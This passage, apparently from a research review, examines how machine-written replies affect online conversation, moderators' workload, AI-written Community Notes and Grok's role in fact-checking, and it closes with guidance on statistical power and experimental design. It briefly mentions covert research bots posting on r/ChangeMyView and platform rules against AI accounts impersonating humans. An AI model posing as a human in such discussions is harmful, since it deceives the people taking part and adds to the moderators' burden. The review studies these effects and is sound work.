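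We also don't know whether people came back for the influencer, the other fans or the AI. Some may have commented again to see what the AI would say next, much as Weibo's users wrote more posts about CommentRobot. Sorting the later comments by whom they address would help answer this.

### When people write with AI tools

In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Møller and colleagues tested what happens when AI helps people write. The 680 participants discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Besides the chatbot and the ready-made replies, the team tested a tool that gave feedback on drafts and one that suggested ways to start a conversation. The control groups had no AI.

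| Tool | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Length, dislikes | Perceived quality of comments, ratings of replies received |
| Ready-made replies | Length, dislikes, "love" reactions | No clear fall |
| Feedback on drafts | Length, dislikes | Ratings of replies received |
| Conversation starters | Length, dislikes, equality of participation | Perceived quality of comments, ratings of replies received |

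Equality of participation shows whether a few people do most of the talking. The team measured it with normalised entropy:

equality = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of comments that person i wrote and n is the number of people. If five people each write a fifth of the comments, the score is 1. If one person writes 60% and the others write 10% each, it is about 0.76. Conversation starters probably raised this score by helping quieter members join in, but readers didn't think this made the conversation better.

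The drop in ratings is less certain than it looks in the table. When Møller and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, gender, education, employment and politics, only conversation starters clearly lowered the ratings people gave the replies they received, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.004). The drop was 0.18 points for the chatbot (p = 0.079) and 0.09 for feedback. This analysis seems to treat members of the same group as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

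The team also reports that conversation starters made a comment more likely to get a reply. In groups that had the tool, comments written with it had about 35% higher odds of a reply than those written without it (p = 0.021). But participants chose when to use the tool, and may have used it mainly on comments that were already attracting interest. A randomised comparison would need to include all comments in those groups and all comments in the control groups.

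AI text can also make people's comments more alike. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social networks. AI summaries of threads improved the quality of participants' comments and did not systematically make them more toxic, but participants engaged less with the threads and their comments came closer in meaning to the summaries.

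That similarity could mean that people repeated the AI's opinions or only that they stayed on topic. Adding a group that reads summaries written by people would show whether AI summaries have a different effect. Researchers should also measure how similar participants' comments are to one another, because ten people can borrow ten different points from the same summary and still write different comments. They should compare passages of equal length, because longer passages usually have a smaller share of distinct words even when the writing is just as varied. In the study by Møller and colleagues, comments in the chatbot groups were about 50% longer than those in the control groups.

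### Replies to Grok

People respond less to Grok's replies than to one another's. *@GrokSet* examined 182,707 threads from March to October 2025, leaving out each thread's opening post, and found that Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's did. However, people quoted Grok's replies slightly more often, an average of 0.68 times each compared with 0.55 for human replies.

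Grok's own answers may have created much of the gap in replies. Suppose a thread consists of a post, a user's request to Grok and Grok's answer. The request has one reply, from Grok, and Grok's answer has none. No person has responded to either, but the user's request appears to have done better. Measured in natural logarithms of replies plus one, the gap in this thread is 0.69, larger than the study's overall estimate of 0.47. Counting only replies by people would remove this problem.

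Every thread in the collection contained Grok, so the study can't show how Grok changes a thread. When nobody answers Grok, its reply may have settled the argument and ended the thread sooner, or people may have ignored it and carried on arguing as they would have anyway. To tell which happened, researchers need similar threads without Grok.

X may have created such threads by limiting Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high. Researchers could compare requests that non-paying users made just before and just after a limit began, if they know exactly when it began. They would need to check that the threads themselves hadn't changed, because a major news story could both increase demand and make arguments livelier.

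### Awards from people and bots

Attention from a machine doesn't always make people more active. In an experiment on Reddit, Oda and colleagues divided 2,442 users into nine groups of 263 to 275. Users in eight of the groups received an award from an account that appeared to be either a human or a bot, with one of four reasons: clear logic, empathy, moral integrity or winning a lottery. The ninth group received no award. Other users could see an award's badge, but only the recipient saw who had sent it and why.

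None of the awards significantly increased how many posts and comments, or how many words, recipients wrote over the next 12 hours. But recipients were more likely to send a private message to an account that seemed human, usually to thank it. They were also less likely to write to a human account that mentioned a lottery than to one that praised their logic. A study of public comments alone would have missed these messages.

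People who received a lottery award from a bot wrote fewer posts and comments (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) than the control group. The team had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected values. A strict correction for the eight awards compared with the control group raises the smaller p-value to 0.072 (0.009 × 8), which is above 0.05 even before allowing for the second outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the award reduced writing, though the effect is worth testing again.

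The experiment may also have missed a small benefit. The team notes that activity on Reddit comes in bursts, which makes weak effects hard to detect. They also note that an earlier experiment found that anonymous awards increased effort. That experiment had about three times as many users and only two conditions.

### Whom people choose to follow

A machine's reply can also influence whom people listen to next. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, read three responses and could then change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, while in the treatment group one came from a bot that had been given the truth about the statement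 and tailored its argument to the reader. Participants then saw six accounts and chose three to follow. They did this for three rounds.

The bot made participants' beliefs more accurate. On a five-point scale, beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth in the treatment group and 0.10 points in the control group. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups' labels.)

The team also reports that 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once, and that 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. These figures imply that participants followed the bot in between 49% and 60% of rounds. Someone who picked three of the six accounts at random would follow it half the time, so participants may have chosen it barely more often than chance. Their choices were more consistent than chance, however, as about 38% followed the bot every time, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked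 at random in each round.

Participants in the treatment group also followed people with more accurate beliefs. Proma and colleagues measured how far the followed accounts were from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 4, after leaving out the most accurate account each participant followed. The average was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group.

Leaving out the most accurate account could produce part of that gap. Suppose a control participant follows three people whose answers are 1, 2 and 3 points from the truth. Leaving out the most accurate person gives an average error of 2.5 points. If a treatment participant follows the bot and two people, leaving out the bot keeps both people in the average. If those two are typical of the same three people, their average error is 2 points. The two participants differ by 0.5 points even though neither has better judgement about people.

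The bots had also made the other participants in the treatment group more accurate. If the six accounts displayed revised answers, even choosing whom to follow at random would have produced a more accurate network in that group. A better test would compare the people each participant followed with the people the software offered, excluding the bot in both cases.

### Suspicion and accusations

People may also become suspicious of one another once they know machines are present. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants in groups with AI tools were about three times as likely as those in the control groups to suspect one another of using AI. The instructions for the control groups banned outside AI tools.

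Much of this increase may have come from the instructions rather than the writing, since participants with an AI tool could guess that the others had one too. Their suspicions also didn't closely match actual use. In the chatbot groups, 94.4% of participants used the tool at least once, but participants suspected only 38.9% of the others. In the groups with ready-made replies, fewer people used the tool (64.3%) but suspicion was higher (43.6%), perhaps because those comments were wholly machine-written. Telling one group that AI tools are available without providing any would show how much suspicion the announcement alone creates.

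Proma and colleagues found similar mistakes. After their experiment, 51% of the treatment group said they had interacted with a bot, but so did 22% of the control group, even though they had not. The consent form had warned everyone that a bot might be present.

A survey that asks people whether they have met a bot therefore needs the same correction as an imperfect detector. If 30% of a forum's users said yes, and the error rates from this experiment applied, the real share who had met one would be (30 − 22) ÷ (51 − 22), or about 28%. If 22% said yes, the best estimate would be zero. The error rates would probably differ on a forum where nobody had warned users about bots.

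Both studies asked people privately, but a public accusation can harm a conversation in ways that a private suspicion doesn't. The accused person may leave, and others may stop answering them. To measure accusations, researchers could search replies for words such as "bot" and "ChatGPT", then check by hand which replies accuse another participant. They should report accusations per 1,000 human replies, because more accusations may be justified in a thread full of bots. They should also track accusations against people separately, since those do the most harm.

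Forums that forbid accusations, as r/ChangeMyView seems to, will have few of them no matter how suspicious their members are. Researchers studying these forums could ask members about their suspicions, or ask moderators for the comments they removed.

### Fitting the findings together

The results seem to conflict mainly because the studies counted different people's behaviour in different places.

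| Study | Whom the machine addressed | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A post's author, in public | Comments under that post | Rose |
| Gao and colleagues | A post's author, in public | The author's later posts | No overall rise |
| *When Influencers Delegate Replies* | A commenter, in public | The commenter's later comments to the same influencer | Rose for about two weeks |
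| Oda and colleagues | An award's recipient, in private | The recipient's activity across Reddit | No rise |
| *@GrokSet* | The user who tagged Grok, in public | Replies to Grok itself | Fewer than people's replies got |

Activity rose under the post that the machine commented on and around the influencer whose account it used, but researchers found no rise when they counted everything a person wrote, possibly because machine replies move conversation from one place to another. Someone who spends ten minutes a day commenting may join a thread that CommentRobot has livened up and skip another. The first thread gains a comment, and a study that covers only answered posts won't record the loss in the second.

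The studies also differ in other ways. On Reddit, the bot gave awards rather than replies, and nobody else could see that a bot had given them, so they couldn't draw others into a discussion. The Weibo results on later posting cover only the posts' authors. At least some of the additional comments came from other people, and the study didn't measure their activity elsewhere.

To test whether bot replies create new conversation or only move it from elsewhere on the site, researchers could randomly choose which authors an openly automated account answers. They would sample each author's followers beforehand, because a bot comment may change who joins a thread. Over the next month, they would count everything the authors and sampled followers wrote across the site, separating replies to people from replies to machines. If the bot created new conversation, the followers' total replies to people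 would rise. If it only moved conversation, those replies would increase under the answered posts and fall by about as much elsewhere.

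## Measuring the work that falls on moderators

Synthetic replies can make work for moderators even if they don't affect readers, because someone has to read a suspicious reply before deciding it is harmless. On Reddit, volunteer moderators do much of this reading in the communities they run, called subreddits. Paid staff, called admins, enforce sitewide rules.

### What to count

Platforms publish figures for some parts of this work, but only moderators know about the others.

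| Part of the work | What to measure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Replies arriving | Human and synthetic replies a day | Platforms publish some totals, but the synthetic share takes a detector |
| Flags | Replies waiting for a person's decision | Platforms and moderators can count these, but few publish them |
| Reviews | Minutes a person spends on each flag | Moderators, or software that times them |
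| Wrong removals | Human replies removed as synthetic | A second review of a random sample |
| Appeals | Number of appeals and minutes spent on each | Platforms for their own decisions, moderators for theirs |
| Rules | Hours spent writing and explaining them | Only moderators |

The detector in the earlier example flagged 12,500 of a platform's 100,000 daily replies. Of the flagged replies, 8,000 were machine-written and 4,500 were written by humans. If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each flagged reply, review takes about 104 person-hours a day.

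Now suppose synthetic replies rise from 10,000 to 22,500 a day while human replies stay at 90,000. The same detector flags 22,500 replies in total, which take about 188 hours to review. Total replies have grown by only 12.5%, but review work has grown by 80%, because synthetic replies made up 64% of the original flags and their number has grown by 125%.

Even if no replies were synthetic, the detector would flag 4,500 human replies a day, and moderators would need 37.5 hours to review them.

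Wrong removals create more work because some writers appeal. Suppose the detector flags 4,500 human replies a day and reviewers wrongly remove a fifth of them. If a third of the 900 affected writers appeal and each appeal takes five minutes, the 300 appeals add 25 hours of work a day. The share wrongly removed may be higher than a fifth, because people are poor at recognising machine-written text.

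Hours worked may also fail to reflect a rise in demand. If the team has only 104 hours a day, it will leave 10,000 of the 22,500 flags unread, and a study that records only hours will find no increase in demand. Researchers should also record how many flags are waiting and for how long.

### What moderators report

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. The moderators were recruited from communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews show what the work involves but not how common it is.

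Three of the 15 moderators said AI content had increased their workload. An r/AskHistorians moderator said users can produce AI text very quickly, while moderators have to read all of it to assess it. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said they might watch a suspected user for some time to avoid banning someone who hadn't used AI. Software that times how long a moderator looks at each flag would miss most of that effort.

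Automated tools gave limited help. Six moderators pasted posts into detectors, but one moderator found that a detector flagged every poem as AI-written because the poems were short.

Seven moderators said that AI content had decreased after they introduced rules against it. They may be right, but they could only count what they noticed, and a rule gives people who want to break it a reason to hide their AI use better. Moderators' level of concern also doesn't reliably predict future problems. Lloyd and colleagues recorded low concern from both r/ChangeMyView moderators they interviewed, a little over a year before the University of Zurich's covert bots began posting there.

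Writing rules takes time too, and communities often have to revise them. Moderators of r/CryptoCurrency first allowed AI text if users disclosed it, but many users didn't disclose it, and the community later banned AI text. Moderators of r/museum banned AI content after users protested against it, then gradually let some back in, and users protested again. In 2026, moderators of r/biohackers changed their policy after coordinated marketing campaigns, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*.

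As of 2023, most communities had avoided this work. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman searched subreddits' rules that summer and found that 4% of subreddits had rules about AI, but 20% of the largest 1% did. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues examined over 300,000 subreddits in *AI Rules?* (2024) and found that the number with such rules more than doubled in a year.

None of this shows how many minutes moderators spend on the work. To find out, researchers could ask moderators to install software that times their reviews and to keep a short weekly diary of their other work, such as arguing about a rule or answering an angry message.

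### What platforms publish

Reddit reports that users created 2.2 billion posts and comments from July to December 2025. Moderators removed over 81 million of them, 68.6% with automated tools. They removed the other 25 million or so by hand, which is roughly 138,000 a day. If we assume each manual removal takes 30 seconds, that is about 1,150 hours of work a day.

That figure covers everything moderators remove, including off-topic and badly formatted posts, and Reddit doesn't say how much of it a machine wrote. The figure leaves out posts and comments that moderators reviewed and kept. If the reviewers in the example above made no mistakes, they would remove 8,000 replies and keep 4,500, so a count of removals would miss 36% of their reviews.

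Reddit's widely reported figure of 25,000 a day has a similar problem. InternetUA described these as bot-made posts and comments, but The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) quotes Reddit as calling them "spammy posts and comments", which could include spam that people wrote. Reddit also attributed the growth in detected spam to its tools, so the count can rise because detection has improved, even if the amount of spam hasn't changed.

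Platforms were already removing many comments before language models could have written many of them. YouTube removed more than 228 million in the first three months of 2019, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Automated systems were the first to flag 99.3% of these. A large removal total today is therefore not evidence of many machine-written comments.

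Some platforms publish how long they take to act on content, but these times don't measure how long moderators spend working on it. Snap reports that the median time from detection to final action in the second half of 2025 was under a minute for spam and one minute for harassment. This includes any time a report spends waiting, and software may make some of the decisions. If a report waits an hour and a moderator then handles it in ten seconds, the recorded time is just over an hour, even though the moderator worked for only ten seconds.

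Discourse (2026), a company that makes forum software, reports that in 2025 users of its own small forum flagged 2,216 items and software flagged another 1,648. If each item took 30 seconds to review, the total was about 32 hours. Larger platforms could also publish their counts of user and software flags, ideally with a separate count of flags for suspected AI.

A platform's reported rate of wrong removals depends heavily on the denominator it chooses. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, so the number of mistakes could still be very large.

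In the example above, the 900 wrong removals are 0.9% of all replies. If the reviewers also correctly removed all 8,000 synthetic replies that the detector flagged, the wrong removals make up about 10% of all removals. The second percentage shows how likely a removal is to be wrong, and calculating it from Meta's figure requires the total number of removals.

Removal counts also can't show which removals were wrong. *The Gray Area* (2026) studied disagreement among Reddit moderators using moderation logs, which record decisions by both people and bots. When moderators disagree about a comment, there may be no single correct answer. Researchers who check removals should therefore have several moderators judge each reply independently, and report how often the moderators disagree.

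### Rules against automated replies

Platforms can also reduce the work by stopping replies before anyone has to review them. In January 2026, for example, X banned apps that pay users to post, which X's Nikita Bier blamed for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", as ForkLog reports. In February it began letting developers' programs reply to a post only if its author had mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts, according to PiunikaWeb.

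X's developer guidance allows an app to answer people who ask it for help, but not to reply to everyone who uses a certain keyword. An AI account may not impersonate a human, even if X has approved the account.

Reddit introduced an "App" label for permitted automated accounts in April 2026, according to PPC Land. Its rules now require bots and AI agents to identify themselves and register, and forbid using software to create accounts.

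The rules on both sites mostly concern accounts and programs, so they do little about AI-assisted replies. A person who pastes ChatGPT's answer into Reddit is not running an automated account, and Reddit has no blanket policy on AI content, according to Tech Brew. Volunteer moderators therefore have to decide how to handle replies when nothing about the account suggests that AI was used.

Blocking replies in advance also makes them harder to count. A platform may report fewer removals after a new rule because fewer synthetic replies get through, or because its staff have stopped looking for them. The platform could show which explanation is right by publishing the number of blocked attempts alongside removals, though one program may try many times after being blocked.

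### Classifiers that read the comments

Some misinformation classifiers use the comments under a post as well as the post itself, since readers often point out that a story is false. Synthetic comments can mislead both these classifiers and people. The loss of accuracy may be negligible if the classifier gives comments little weight, but large if it relies on them and someone designs comments to fool it.

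Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier judges 80% of posts correctly from the post alone and 88% when it also reads human comments. Misleading synthetic comments reduce this to 70%. Among 10,000 posts, mistakes rise from 1,200 to 3,000, and moderators have to deal with many of them. The platform could bring accuracy back to 80% by ignoring comments, but it would still lose the 8 percentage points that human comments used to add.

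Researchers should test the same classifier on the same posts with three sets of comments: one written by people, one by a model expressing the same opinions, and one by a model told to mislead. If accuracy fell only with the third set, the problem would be the comments' stance rather than who wrote them.

### AI-written Community Notes

Language models can also do some of the work by writing Community Notes. X shows a note to the public only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

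Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker ran a system that searched the web, wrote notes and submitted them under an AI label. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, so nearly half had no human-written note.

Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher than human ones on a 0-to-100 scale. In one version of the analysis, the advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. That difference matters because a note needs support from both sides to appear.

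Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI system often started late because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged the post as potentially misleading. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note also received only 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and X's scoring system is less likely to approve a note with few ratings.

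Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18), but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of notes that would have been shown publicly. Raters seem to have found the AI notes at least as helpful as the human ones, though raters can be wrong about the facts.

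A helpful AI note saves someone the work of writing it, but people still have to rate it, and rating poor notes is extra work without any benefit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X will show it. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, and describe the company's own AI writer. It tries to save raters' time by predicting which posts need notes, discarding weak drafts, and deleting notes that do badly after as few as three ratings.

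In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced almost four times as many helpful notes per rating as other writers did. Part of this advantage comes from deleting failed notes early, which human writers could also do. Miller and colleagues didn't measure how long a rating takes, and a note with complicated sources may take longer to check.

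The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers in September 2025. People now seem to write fewer helpful notes, although Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. If the company's AI writer still had a 52% share in September 2026, human writers produced at most 48% of a total that was 1.86 times the old one. Their output was therefore at most 0.89 times the old total, a fall of at least 11%.

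This doesn't show that AI writers drove people away. Volunteers may have left for other reasons, or raters may have shifted their attention from volunteers' notes to AI notes. A few departures could also have a large effect, since *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

### Whether Grok reduced note writing

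Some of the decline may have started before AI note writers existed. Since Grok's public launch on X in March 2025, some people may have asked it about a post instead of requesting or writing a note. That would spare volunteers some work but also weaken a system that depends on them.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to estimate how much Community Notes activity there would have been without Grok. In the three months after the launch, there were significantly fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than they estimated. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suggested that chatbots may replace Community Notes, but said their data didn't show that Grok caused the fall.

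Participation was already declining, according to Indicator. A trend drawn from three months can miss a decline that is speeding up, and anything else that changed on X that spring would look like an effect of Grok.

Studies of individual posts give little sign that Grok replaces notes. Among 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, Bobek and colleagues found no significant association between the number of questions to Grok and the chance of a note request or a helpful note, after controlling for likes, replies, topics and other differences between posts. But because every post had at least one question to Grok, the study couldn't compare posts with and without questions. It also can't detect whether a volunteer has stopped writing notes altogether.

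It is unclear how much sooner people ask Grok about a post than write a note on it. Bobek and colleagues report that questions asking Grok to verify a post came about four hours before the first written note, but they compared medians from different sets of posts, because most posts that people ask Grok about never receive a note. Wack and Warren compared times within the same posts in early 2026. Among 4,565 posts with both a note and a question to Grok, the note came first 45.5% of the time, and the median note came only half an hour after the question.

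Grok can't have discouraged the notes that were written before anyone asked it. But this comparison includes only posts that have a note, so we can't use it to count the notes Grok prevented. If someone read Grok's answer and decided not to write a note, the post would be among the 84.4% in Wack and Warren's data that had none, and many of those would have had none anyway.

Grok usually reaches people before a public note does. Of the 968 posts displaying a note when Wack and Warren collected their data, only 5.7% had displayed one before the first question to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. This speed explains why someone might choose Grok, but it doesn't show that people who asked Grok would otherwise have written a note.

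The fall after March 2025 therefore suggests that Grok replaced some note writing, but the timing data neither confirm nor rule this out. Any replacement would have a drawback, since *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes judged misleading.

X could run a better test using the periods when only paying subscribers can get answers from Grok. If people ask Grok instead of requesting notes, requests from non-paying users should rise during these periods relative to those from paying users. Researchers would have to separate human-written notes from AI-written ones, because X now uses questions such as "@grok is this true?" to help choose which posts to offer to AI note writers, and a question to Grok may therefore lead to a note that no volunteer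 had to write.

### A staggered experiment

To find out how much work synthetic replies cause moderators, researchers need communities that get fewer of them for reasons unrelated to how busy their moderators are. Researchers could introduce a rule against undisclosed automated replies in many communities, starting at a randomly chosen time in each. Communities still waiting for the rule serve as a comparison, and recruitment should be easier because every community eventually gets it.

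A written rule may discourage some synthetic replies, but it also adds work for moderators, who have to look for the rest, explain the rule and hear appeals. If moderators worked fewer hours under the rule, that would show it helped overall, but not how much work synthetic replies had caused. Measuring that would require the platform to block replies from unregistered automated accounts before moderators see them. The researchers could introduce the rule first and the platform's filter several months later, each in random order.

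In a made-up example, moderators in the first communities to get the filter go from 40 hours of work a week to 34. Meanwhile, moderators in communities still waiting for it go from 40 to 44 because of an election. A simple before-and-after comparison would give a saving of 6 hours a week, but the better estimate is 10, because it includes the 4-hour rise that would probably have happened without the filter.

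That estimate would be too high if bots moved from the filtered communities to those still waiting. If displaced bots, rather than the election, caused the whole rise to 44, the filter saved only 6 hours where it operated and created extra work elsewhere. Researchers could check by following accounts the filter blocked and measuring replies in similar communities outside the study. They should also give the same start date to communities that share moderators, since some of the people Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed ran 25 subreddits.

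The researchers would start timing reviews and collecting diaries at least two months before the first community adopted the rule. Each month, they would ask moderators from other communities to judge a random sample of removed and kept replies, without telling them when each reply was posted or whether it had been removed. Otherwise, a community could appear to save time by removing more replies without reading them properly.

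They would also need to count human replies, to check that moderators' hours haven't fallen because people stopped taking part. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman cite a study of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which found that a ban on generative AI reduced the number and quality of questions and answers.

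## Separating an effect from ordinary variation

Posts and readers vary so much that two groups will almost never have exactly the same average, even if researchers treat them identically. Researchers can therefore mistake chance for an effect or miss a real one. A larger sample makes both mistakes less likely, but it can't fix a design in which the groups influence each other or contain different kinds of people.

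### Rare actions

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. They also aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they care about. When the outcome is something each person either does or doesn't do, such as clicking a link, each arm needs this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who act in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

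Suppose 0.25% of the people who see a post expand it, about the rate in Donati and Song's Facebook experiment, and a reply raises this to 0.30%. That increase of a fifth is only one more person in every 2,000, so detecting it takes about 172,000 people per arm.

The number of people needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. On Facebook, opposing comments raised the link click rate from 0.228% to 0.262%. If machine-written comments raised it to 0.273%, an effect one third larger, detecting the difference between human and machine comments would take about 3.5 million people per arm. At a cent per person, each arm would cost $35,000. Studies of authorship should probably use a more common outcome than link clicks.

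### Small studies and exaggerated effects

For an average, such as a credibility rating, the formula is simpler:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Lu and colleagues' experiment had 176 people, or about 59 per arm. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.52 standard deviations or more. An observed difference must be at least about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant, so a true effect smaller than that can reach significance only if chance makes it look bigger. The table shows what happens to studies of this size.

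| True effect (d) | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate when significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.44 | 4.4 times |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.46 | 2.3 times |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.49 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.57 | 1.1 times |

The significant estimates look much alike whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.3, so a reader who sees only significant results can't tell which it is. Lu and colleagues' estimated effects on discernment, 0.61 and 0.73, are far enough past the significance threshold that chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but the true effects are probably somewhat smaller.

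Low power is common even in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect its true effect. A significant result from such a trial overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme example by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in which a study had 6% power. Significant results exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7, and 24% had the wrong sign.

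The exaggeration also makes the next study too small if researchers use the published effect to plan it. A team planning for an effect of 0.6 would recruit 44 people per arm. If the true effect is 0.3, the team needs about 175 per arm, and with 44 it has only a 29% chance of detecting the effect. The second study will probably fail to confirm the first, and people may conclude that the effect has vanished. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

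Small pilots can also underestimate how much users vary. Oda and colleagues planned their Reddit experiment from a pilot with 40 users in each of four conditions. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.1 and a difference of 0.03 between treatments, which led them to about 250 users per condition. But the main experiment's data had many zeros and a few extreme values. A pilot of 160 people would include only one or two from the most active 1%, so its estimate of the standard deviation can easily be too low.

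### Heavy tails

Extreme values matter even more for reposts, because a few posts get most of them. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of reposts instead, so that every doubling counts the same. Suppose the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve. The top 1% of posts then get about 37% of all reposts. A 20% rise adds 0.18 to the logarithm, so detecting it takes:

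n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.18² ≈ 1,900 posts per arm

Comparing ordinary averages would take about 26,000 posts per arm, because one viral post can shift an arm's average.

A standard deviation of 2 is realistic for the natural logarithm of engagement. In Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn data, the median post had 76 reactions and comments and the mean was 373. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.8. The cutoff for the top 1% of posts gives the same figure.

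Analyzing the logarithm of reaction counts shows how a typical post does, and can give a different result from analyzing the average count, which reflects the total. When Wu and colleagues compared posts across authors using logarithms, posts at the top of the AI scale had about 6% fewer reactions than posts at the bottom. When they used Poisson regression, which estimates the change in the average count, posts at the top had about 52% more. Both results were statistically significant. AI-heavy posts may usually get slightly fewer reactions, while a few get far more. Measuring how much synthetic replies add to a false story's total spread requires the average, even though it takes a much larger sample.

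Adding one to every count before taking logarithms makes percentages hard to interpret, as with the likes in *@GrokSet*. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the estimate also depends on the units whenever a treatment changes how many cases are zero. If a reply raises the share of threads that anyone reads by 5 percentage points, recording reading time in seconds instead of minutes could add about 0.2 to the estimated effect, which would look like a further rise of more than 20%.

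Poisson regression avoids this problem, although viral posts still make its estimates noisy. Chen and Roth also suggest estimating separate effects on whether the outcome is above zero and on its size when it is. The effect on size should be interpreted carefully, because a reply may change which posts get any reposts.

The Mann-Whitney test, which Oda and colleagues used, compares ranks instead. It checks whether a random post from one arm tends to get more reposts than a random post from the other. A viral post counts only as the highest rank, however far ahead it is. In the example above, a 20% rise means that a treated post gets more reposts than a control post 52.6% of the time. The test needs about 2,000 posts per arm, only slightly more than the comparison of logarithms, but it can't show how many reposts the reply added.

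Researchers can further reduce the number of posts they need by adjusting for each post's activity before the reply. If that activity correlates at r with the post's final result, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 reduces the requirement from 1,900 posts per arm to under 1,000. The adjustment must use only activity from before the reply.

With heavy-tailed outcomes, this may not be enough. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) reports that trimming as few as 0.1% of an experiment's subjects can drastically reduce the sample needed. *STATE* (2024) instead uses a model that allows for extreme values, and reports cutting the variance by more than half compared with leading methods. But trimming removes the effect under study if replies matter mainly by making a few posts go viral. In the example above, the top 0.1% of posts get about 14% of all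 reposts.

### Several judgements by one person

Survey participants usually judge several posts, and judgements by the same person resemble one another. Researchers can work out how much information is lost with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements.

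Suppose 1,000 people judge 8 posts each and the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.2. The design effect is 2.4, so the 8,000 judgements give about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. Doubling the posts to 16 per person raises this effective sample size only to 4,000, while doubling the people raises it to about 6,700. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than asking each person for more answers.

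The formula applies when each person stays in one arm. If people see posts from every arm, comparing each person's answers across arms removes much of the variation between people. But someone who sees one AI label may then suspect the unlabelled replies, so this design works poorly for testing labels.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. Each advertisement in Donati and Song's experiment reached about 14,600 people. A correlation of 0.0001 among them would give a design effect of about 2.5 and cut the effective sample by more than half. The team therefore calculated the uncertainty in its results from the 72 advertisements instead of treating a million people as independent.

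A study with few stories has a similar weakness, because one odd story or comment can produce the whole result. Donati and Song repeated their analysis, leaving out one version of the post each time, and the estimates stayed stable.

### Spillover between arms

When both arms of an experiment share a thread, readers in one arm can influence readers in the other. If half the readers see an AI label on a reply, one of them may write "this is a bot" underneath, where the other half can read it. If the label raises the target post's rating by 0.3 points, and a third of the unlabelled readers learn about the bot and react the same way, the measured effect is 0.2 points.

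Spillover can also inflate an effect. If a reply brings its post 500 views that would otherwise have gone to a post in the control arm, the gap between the two posts grows by 1,000 while total views stay the same.

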